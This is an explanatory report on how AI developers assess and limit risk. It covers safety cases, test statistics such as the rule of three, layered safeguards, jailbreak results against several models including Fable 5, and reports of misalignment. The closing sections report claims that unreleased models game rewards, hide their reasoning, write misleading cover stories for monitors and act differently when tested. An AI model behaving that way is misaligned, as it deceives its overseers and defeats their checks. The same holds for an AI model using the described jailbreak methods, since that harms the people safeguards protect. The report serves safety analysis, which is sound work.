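For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. In risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. OpenAI ranked slightly ahead of the other two companies with a C+ because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

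The grades measure how well companies look for danger. The experts considered, among other things, whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, runs trials of how much a model helps people do harm, gives outsiders access before release, and pays people who report weaknesses. A company could therefore earn a high grade for thoroughly testing a model that turned out to be very dangerous. The Future of Life Institute also found that the leading companies' updated safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. It recommended that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

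The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't account for Astra. The institute could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Each expert also decided how much weight to give each factor. A C+ is therefore an informed opinion about a company's published practice, based mostly on documents that any outsider can read.

### Would a safety case fill the gap?

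A safety case has to make the steps from evidence to conclusion explicit. It states a claim, gives an argument for it, attaches evidence to each step of the argument, and lists the conditions that would overturn it. A very simplified case for Astra might look like this, with an invented limit:

- **Claim:** public access to Astra, with its safeguards, adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage.
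- **Argument:** few people capable of such an attack will try to use Astra, the safeguards will stop nearly all of them, and OpenAI will notice and ban most of the others before they finish.
- **Evidence:** intelligence on the number of attackers, jailbreak tests of the whole product, and records of how quickly OpenAI has banned malicious users.
- **Conditions that would overturn it:** somebody finds a jailbreak that works on many tasks, attackers prove more numerous than assumed, or Astra turns out to behave better in tests than in real use.

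The 91.5 percent refusal rate would support only part of one step in this argument. A reader would quickly see if the developer had no evidence about the number of attackers. The developer also has to write down in advance what would overturn the case, which makes a bad result harder to explain away later.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation as a step towards full safety cases. It would come before some kinds of training, whereas a system card comes out when the model does. The timing matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, when the public product's safeguards were off. Google DeepMind's framework also calls for a safety case when a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, according to Samadi.

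How much confidence would such a case deserve? If an argument has five independent steps and each is 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about 77 percent. The possibility of a mistake also limits how low a risk the case can establish. Suppose that a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then:

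0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

That risk is about 1 in 1,700, six times what the developer calculated, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. More jailbreak tests would hardly reduce it unless they also made the argument less likely to be wrong.

Other industries have learned that people can write a safety case without finding the danger. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review later found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An AI developer eager to release a model could easily make the same kind of mistake. Its safety case would deserve more trust if somebody outside the company, with access to the internal report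 and no stake in the release, had tried hard to prove it wrong.

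## How much testing would prove that harm is rare?

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would still pass this test about three times in four. A clean result can only show that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the size of the test.

### The rule of three

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would have made the clean result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't rule out is therefore the solution of:

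(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 conversations without a failure, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The last column of the table is based on a person who spends one minute checking each conversation and works 2,000 hours a year.

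| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free conversations needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 working years |

If a system completes n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. One failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n. Developers can save time by having another AI model check the results, but if that model detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

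Even a large test cannot rule out rare events. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and by the same rule, any kind of misbehaviour that never appeared could still occur in up to about 1 in 18,000 such tasks.

### From one in a million to thousands a week

Whether 1 in 18,000 is rare enough depends on how many people use the product and how bad the failure is. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, half as many again as ChatGPT had in October 2025, that each user has ten conversations a week, and that one conversation in a million goes badly wrong. All three inputs are assumptions. Multiplying them gives:

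1,200,000,000 × 10 × 0.000001 = 12,000 failures a week

Few people would object to 12,000 rude replies among 12 billion conversations, but the product would be a disaster if the same number of replies encouraged people to attempt suicide.

A developer that wanted fewer than one expected failure a week would need a failure rate below 1 in 12 billion conversations. By the rule of three, showing this would take 36 billion failure-free conversations, or three weeks of the entire public's use. At any scale, to show that a period of use will probably bring fewer than one failure on average, the developer needs three times as many failure-free test conversations as people will have in that period.

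### What engineers found with aircraft and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft and reactors. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour than aviation's limit. A system that just met the target would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

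They also considered whether programmers could extrapolate from their progress in removing bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the same program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same problem can arise when developers stack safeguards around an AI model. An unusual phrasing could easily get past both the model and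 a filter, so if the model wrongly answers 1 harmful request in 1,000 and the filter misses 1 in 1,000, developers can't assume that the product fails only once in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean record should change somebody's beliefs. For a person who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

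t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Someone judging only by 1,000 hours without a failure would give the software an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

People with good reason to trust the software need less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons are often strong enough. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, their formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will miss its target. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically. They still thought strict targets were meaningful. A limit of one failure per billion hours means roughly a 10 percent chance of one such failure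 in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is reasonable to want even if no test can confirm it.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how much testing driverless cars would need, using the death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that their death rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers in 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months.

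Testing alone can be enough when the harm is fairly common or the target is modest. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow for an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time they calculate falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years.

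Language models can be tested far faster than cars, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large company can easily run three million test conversations. It is harder to make sure that those conversations resemble real use and that somebody notices the failures.

### Why AI models are harder to test

According to a mailing-list post by Derek Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini has since endorsed Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, but he points out that their argument depends on the car and the way people use it staying the same. Neither is a safe assumption for a public AI model.

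The rule of three works only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, and attackers do not choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion gets past the safeguards, ordinary users will almost never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The worked example in the section on risk thresholds therefore counted attackers instead of prompts, and allowed the safeguards to fail for only 1 in 40,000 determined attackers. To show that the safeguards meet this limit, a developer would have to observe 120,000 determined attackers, all of whom fail. Even the most lenient limit in that example, 1 in 400, would require 1,200. The attackers would also have to work independently, and people who share jailbreaks online do not.

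Test prompts are also often less independent than they look. A set of 3,000 questions might consist of 30 dangerous topics, each worded 100 ways. If the model tends to handle all versions of a topic alike, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper limit on the share of topics it gets wrong is about 10 percent.

The way a system is used also changes over time, which can make earlier test results less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another. A chatbot with a clean record in conversation may behave differently once its developer connects it to people's email and bank accounts. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them than in public use, even before its use changes.

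When the developer releases a new version, the count of failure-free conversations, strictly speaking, returns to zero, because a change that fixes one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini note that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. Experience with the old version still counts for something. But further training can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the fix, so testing the fix alone is not enough, as it would be for an engineer who replaces one valve in a machine.

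### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how likely a harmful output is. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request today may answer the same request tomorrow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability. Two prompts that both produce no harmful output in a single trial can have very different probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. By measuring these probabilities, a developer can see danger growing before any harmful output occurs.

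Their method uses only the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest probabilities in a set of prompts follow a regular pattern as the set grows. The researchers rescale the ten probabilities so that this pattern should become a straight line, fit the line, and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

Suppose, for example, that the most effective of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and the most effective of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so multiplying the number of prompts by ten multiplied the exponent by three quarters. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about −1.7 for 100,000. The developer would therefore forecast a jailbreak that works about once in 50 tries, even though no prompt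 in the test worked more than once in 1,000.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For the most dangerous prompt, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72 percent of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

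Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that looked for useful instructions in any wording, the researchers' predictions of when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries were correct 75 percent of the time.

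Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test set. The 12 billion weekly conversations in the earlier example are 12 million times as many as 1,000 test prompts. They think the forecast could be extended that far, since reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here: a statistical model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may be wrong at extremely low ones, and nobody can run the experiment that would reveal the error. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which leaves out attackers who adapt to the AI model.

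*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to make rare failures easier to observe. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful outputs. They correct for this by giving less weight to outputs that the original model would have been less likely to write. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while sampling the original model 500 times would usually produce no harmful output. But each estimate covers a single prompt, and the method could miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

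*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. The method samples prompts, keeps the ones with the worst responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as bad, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four steps, the final behaviour's probability is 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

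Eshra and colleagues have so far applied this method only to responses that are far too long or repeat endlessly. They also build their prompts from random numbers, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation imitates real use much more closely, but OpenAI says it loses precision when failures become rare enough. Developers can therefore have realistic prompts or good precision about very rare failures, but no published method clearly provides both.

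### What live use can add

Public use shows how a product behaves under real conditions. A product with 12 billion conversations a week passes 3 billion in less than two days. If the developer could recognise every failure, it would soon know whether ordinary users met a given failure more than once in a billion conversations.

By then the product is already public, and the people harmed in the meantime have in effect been test subjects. A developer can limit this by widening access in steps. Littlewood and Strigini's formula helps show how large the steps can be. After a million conversations without a failure, and with no other reason for confidence, there is an even chance of no failures in the next million, but only a 1 in 10 chance of none in the next nine million. Kalra and Paddock similarly thought that uncertainty about cars would remain whatever companies did before release. They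 recommended pilot studies, with liability shared between developers, insurers, government and consumers, and rules that would change as evidence came in.

Jones and colleagues also suggest using their forecasts on live traffic. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and estimate how much longer the product can run before a failure becomes likely. Drift would affect these forecasts less because they would use current prompts, and the developer might get a warning before any harm occurred.

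Developers learn much less from live use about harms that happen outside the conversation. If somebody gets help with a weapon, the developer may see only a few ordinary-looking questions, and the attack may come years later or never. A first year with no known attacks could mean that the safeguards work, or that nobody capable has tried yet.

For the worst harms, waiting for a track record is impractical. To confirm from experience alone that a model adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, society would have to go 30,000 years without one. A developer that makes such a claim has to base it on other evidence, such as how well the model's safeguards withstand attacks by skilled people.

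## Can safeguards stop misuse of a publicly available model?

Safeguards can stop most attempts at misuse, and the best ones now take far longer to defeat than they did two years ago. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others.

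### What each layer does

The first layer of protection is training the model to decline dangerous requests, which costs little and covers many subjects. This fails when someone words a request in a way that the training didn't prepare the model for. The model also refuses some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at resisting attacks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, differences in general ability explained only about 10 percent of the differences in how well models resisted them.

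Classifiers, the automated filters around the model, are usually smaller AI systems than the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's design. The company writes a list of rules about what is harmful and what is allowed, uses AI to generate many examples that fit the rules, and trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, including attempts to get around the other classifier. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Classifiers fail when they misclassify a harmful exchange as harmless, which is more likely if they are much less capable than the model they guard.

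Safeguards also block many harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more common than malicious ones. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. Out of 100 million requests in a day, it would block 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of blocked requests would be harmless.

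Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, such as a user asking for the parts of an attack one at a time. It often detects misuse only after the model has answered, and a banned attacker can open another account. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions that companies trying to copy its models' abilities have used thousands of fake accounts. Monitoring doesn't refuse individual requests, but if the developer bans a user by mistake, that user loses all access. It also reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to keep records of what they ask.

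The last layer is rapid repair, in which the developer retrains its classifiers to recognise a jailbreak after somebody reports it. This doesn't stop jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, and a hurried repair tends to make the classifiers block harmless requests more often.

The layers reinforce each other because an attacker who has to try many times gives the developer many chances to notice. If each failed attempt carries a 2 percent chance of a ban (an invented figure), an attacker who needs 10 attempts has an 82 percent chance of finishing without a ban, but one who needs 200 has a chance of less than 2 percent. So developers care how long a jailbreak takes to find, even if they can't prevent it altogether. The benefit shrinks if attackers can easily switch accounts, or if one of them publishes a jailbreak that others can copy.

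### How long it takes to break them

In Anthropic's automated tests in 2025, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without the new classifiers, and 4.4 percent succeeded against the same model with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24 percent. People had attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved version for a week, four people got through all eight stages of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

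*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that is more accurate and uses less compute. Its classifiers evaluate an answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can seem harmless on its own. A check that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. It refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and held up well in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

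These are Anthropic's measurements of its own work. AISI has tested safeguards for several companies, and by October 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden answers almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. But the effort required rose between two models released six months apart. For the first, an AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak for biological misuse. For the second, the experts had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours.

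A 40-fold increase in effort is progress, but seven hours is only a day's work for an expert. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It also found that biology was among the best-defended subjects and that protection was often much weaker in others. Hours of human work may become a less useful measure, because AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

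A comparison from July 2026 shows how much developers differ. The nonprofit FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking. The results come from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026):

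| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI had assembled 1,000 of the attacks on each model at random. By the rule of three, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work on either of the two stronger models. This estimate doesn't cover techniques outside the list, and FAR.AI calls its test a floor. The $14,200 is what it spent before stopping, so nobody knows what a jailbreak of those two models would cost. A criminal gang that expects to earn millions could easily spend more.

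Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If Fable 5 refuses to help with something that Grok 4.5 can do just as well, the refusal prevents little harm. Strong safeguards matter most on a model that can do something no other available model can. Anthropic had such a model in April 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model could exploit software flaws as well as find them. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. Mint pointed out that Anthropic stood to benefit if people thought its model was that powerful, but considered the threat credible because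 companies such as Apple and Google, a competitor, had joined the project.

Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", as it later put it. It hadn't said that certain models could never be public, though some people drew that conclusion.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more capable. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When they flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user was notified. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic also required all traffic to be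 retained for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who had previously been able to avoid this.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive who called the settings "deliberately more conservative" and expected false alarms to decline after launch.

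Anthropic based its decision to release Fable 5 on several tests. In a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, outsiders had attacked the classifiers for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One testing partner found that the model complied with no harmful hacking requests, even with the help of 30 published jailbreak techniques. But AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period, and Anthropic released the model without waiting to see whether AISI would succeed. Anthropic did not publish which test result would have stopped the release. It had also lowered its stated aim from reliable prevention to making any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used it on a large scale.

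For two days, Fable 5 gave less effective help to users who seemed to be developing a frontier language model, without telling them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that Anthropic made this safeguard visible after an outcry and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard is harder for attackers to study, but legitimate users can't know when to distrust an answer.

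On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the government's concern. It turned out that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

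In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized safeguards that people had bypassed so quickly. Anthropic replied to the Amazon report that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It said the attack had entered the safety margin without reaching the abilities that made the model dangerous. The safeguards did fail, but if Anthropic's tests were sound, that failure added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

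The government and Anthropic seem to have disagreed about how to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments". It thought Fable 5's risks were acceptable because its safeguards made them comparable to those of models already on the market. This standard limits how much risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models.

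Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, and a new one could get past the classifier much more often. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days.

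Since then, Anthropic has loosened the safeguards twice. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to the weaker model, including ordinary ones about symptoms or lab results. An update in August reduced these handovers by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed in September, and its safeguards against hacking interrupt work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60 percent less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* links these changes to customers' complaints about refusals, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

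Part of the 60 percent came from Anthropic changing its rules to let the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws. In June, the government had acted on a report that was mostly about Fable 5 finding such flaws. Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits, and says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic in April, but within nine weeks Fable 5, a model just as capable, was public. Fable 5 is very good at programming, research and office work, but filters restrict its ability to write exploits, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The case is good evidence that a developer can keep most of a dangerous ability from ordinary users while selling the rest of the model. It is weaker evidence that safeguards stop determined attackers, since Fable 5 has been public for only a few months.

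### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

Dual-use knowledge and abilities, which serve good and bad ends equally well, limit what any filter can do. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. In biology, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

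Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request to look for flaws in a piece of software, and 990 of them are defenders and 10 are attackers. A filter based only on the request can't distinguish the attackers from the defenders, however intelligent it is. If it blocks everyone, it stops 10 attackers and 990 defenders. If it blocks half at random, it stops about 5 attackers and 495 defenders.

The rest of the conversation sometimes reveals what a user wants. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and they are the hardest for the filter to catch.

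A developer can still choose which requests to allow by comparing how much they help attackers and defenders. Anthropic apparently decided that finding flaws helps defenders enough to justify public access but that writing exploits does not, even though security professionals write exploits to test their clients' systems. Anthropic is stricter in biology, where one successful attack could kill a great many people. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Better classifiers can catch fewer harmless questions by mistake, but they won't solve the problem for these researchers, whose requests Anthropic reroutes deliberately. To serve them, the developer has to know something about who is asking, which is the purpose of vetted access.

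Timing can also favour defenders. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the head of its testing team expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months, Axios reported. Later attackers couldn't use any flaw that defenders repaired in that time. AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it thinks strong safeguards on the most capable models can create such a delay, which it calls an adaptation buffer. This works well for software, which companies can often repair in days, but less well for biology, because society would need years to prepare for a new pathogen.

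### What the mathematical limits rule out

Dual use would be a problem even for a filter that interpreted every request correctly. Real filters and models misinterpret some requests, and researchers have proved that some of their weaknesses are unavoidable under certain assumptions.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If training makes the bad part's share very small but doesn't remove it entirely, and the two parts produce recognisably different text, then some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. The prompt doesn't have to be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. If each extra sentence doubled the odds of bad behaviour, a share of one in a million would reach even odds after about 20 sentences. Making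 the bad part another thousand times rarer would add only about 10 sentences.

This result covers only the model, with no classifier checking the prompt or the answer, and assumes that the developer doesn't limit the prompt's length too tightly. It proves that a successful prompt exists, but doesn't show how hard it would be to find.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models an attacker can write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, if the filter has much less computing power than the model. The paper also shows that checking the model's answers is intractable in some settings.

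The assumption about computing power is realistic, since developers want filters that cost much less to run than the model. A developer could avoid it by using a filter as powerful as the model, but that would roughly mean running a second model on every request. Anthropic's newer classifiers are a compromise. Their probes reuse some of the main model's computation by reading its internal activity, and a more expensive classifier runs only when the probes find something suspicious. An attack that gets past the probes would never reach that classifier.

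Both proofs concern the worst case. Under their assumptions, they rule out a guarantee that no prompt will ever get past the safeguards, but they don't rule out an acceptable failure rate. The worked example in the section on risk thresholds allowed 1 in 40,000 determined attackers to succeed. Whether safeguards can meet a limit like that depends on how hard a working prompt is to find, how many people look for one, and how quickly the developer notices and repairs the failure. Nobody can settle this with mathematics, and no published measurement comes close to establishing such a low rate.

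The proofs matter more when even one successful misuse would be intolerable. A developer then can't rely on refusals and filters, and would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the model or keep the model from the public. AISI has seen early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones, although it isn't clear how well this works in practice. This approach seems more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because a model that can write and repair code has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in it.

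## Can a highly capable model be shown not to cause harm on its own?

Developers build refusals and filters mainly to stop people who want to do harm. But a model can also do harm when its user means none, for example by breaking into another company's computers to finish a task. This is called misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals or uses methods its developer and user did not intend. No developer has published evidence that such behaviour will be rare enough in public use of its most capable models, and some people who build these models doubt that anyone can produce such evidence.

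### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that sources had described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that researchers had no technical solution. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

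Mills gives two main reasons for the problem. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, for example by passing a test. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. The second reason is that advanced models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to her sources, some have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor them.

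Mills gives no test results for these claims and doesn't say which models wrote cover stories. She describes her sources as "familiar with the internal debates", which could mean a safety researcher or a salesperson. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that she names none of the employees and includes no reply from executives to the charge that they might put profits before safety. The headline also goes further than the article by calling the models "too powerful to ever release", since some of the insiders expect a solution.

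A company may also have ordinary reasons for not releasing a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, although its staff used it heavily. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell.

Several people have said similar things under their own names. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said that nobody yet knows how to align AI models dependably and that existing techniques can only "nudge" them in the right direction (Fortune, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).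 Axios also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". These statements make Mills's account easier to believe, but they are opinions, and outsiders can't check the observations behind them.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had disadvantages.

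### Why the evidence may weaken as models improve

The pessimists' case doesn't depend on trusting anonymous sources. It is an argument in five steps:

1. Developers judge a model's alignment mainly by observing it in tests, so most of their evidence is about behaviour in tests.
2. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, and may behave differently in the two.
3. Developers can also read the model's written reasoning, but a more capable model may be better at leaving things out of it.
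4. A more capable model can do more damage if it does misbehave.
5. The evidence therefore gets weaker as the possible harm gets worse.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a developer starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned (an invented figure), and that a well-aligned model always passes the tests. If the tests would expose a misaligned model 90 percent of the time, the chance that a model is misaligned after passing them is:

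(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

The table repeats the calculation for tests that are less likely to expose the problem:

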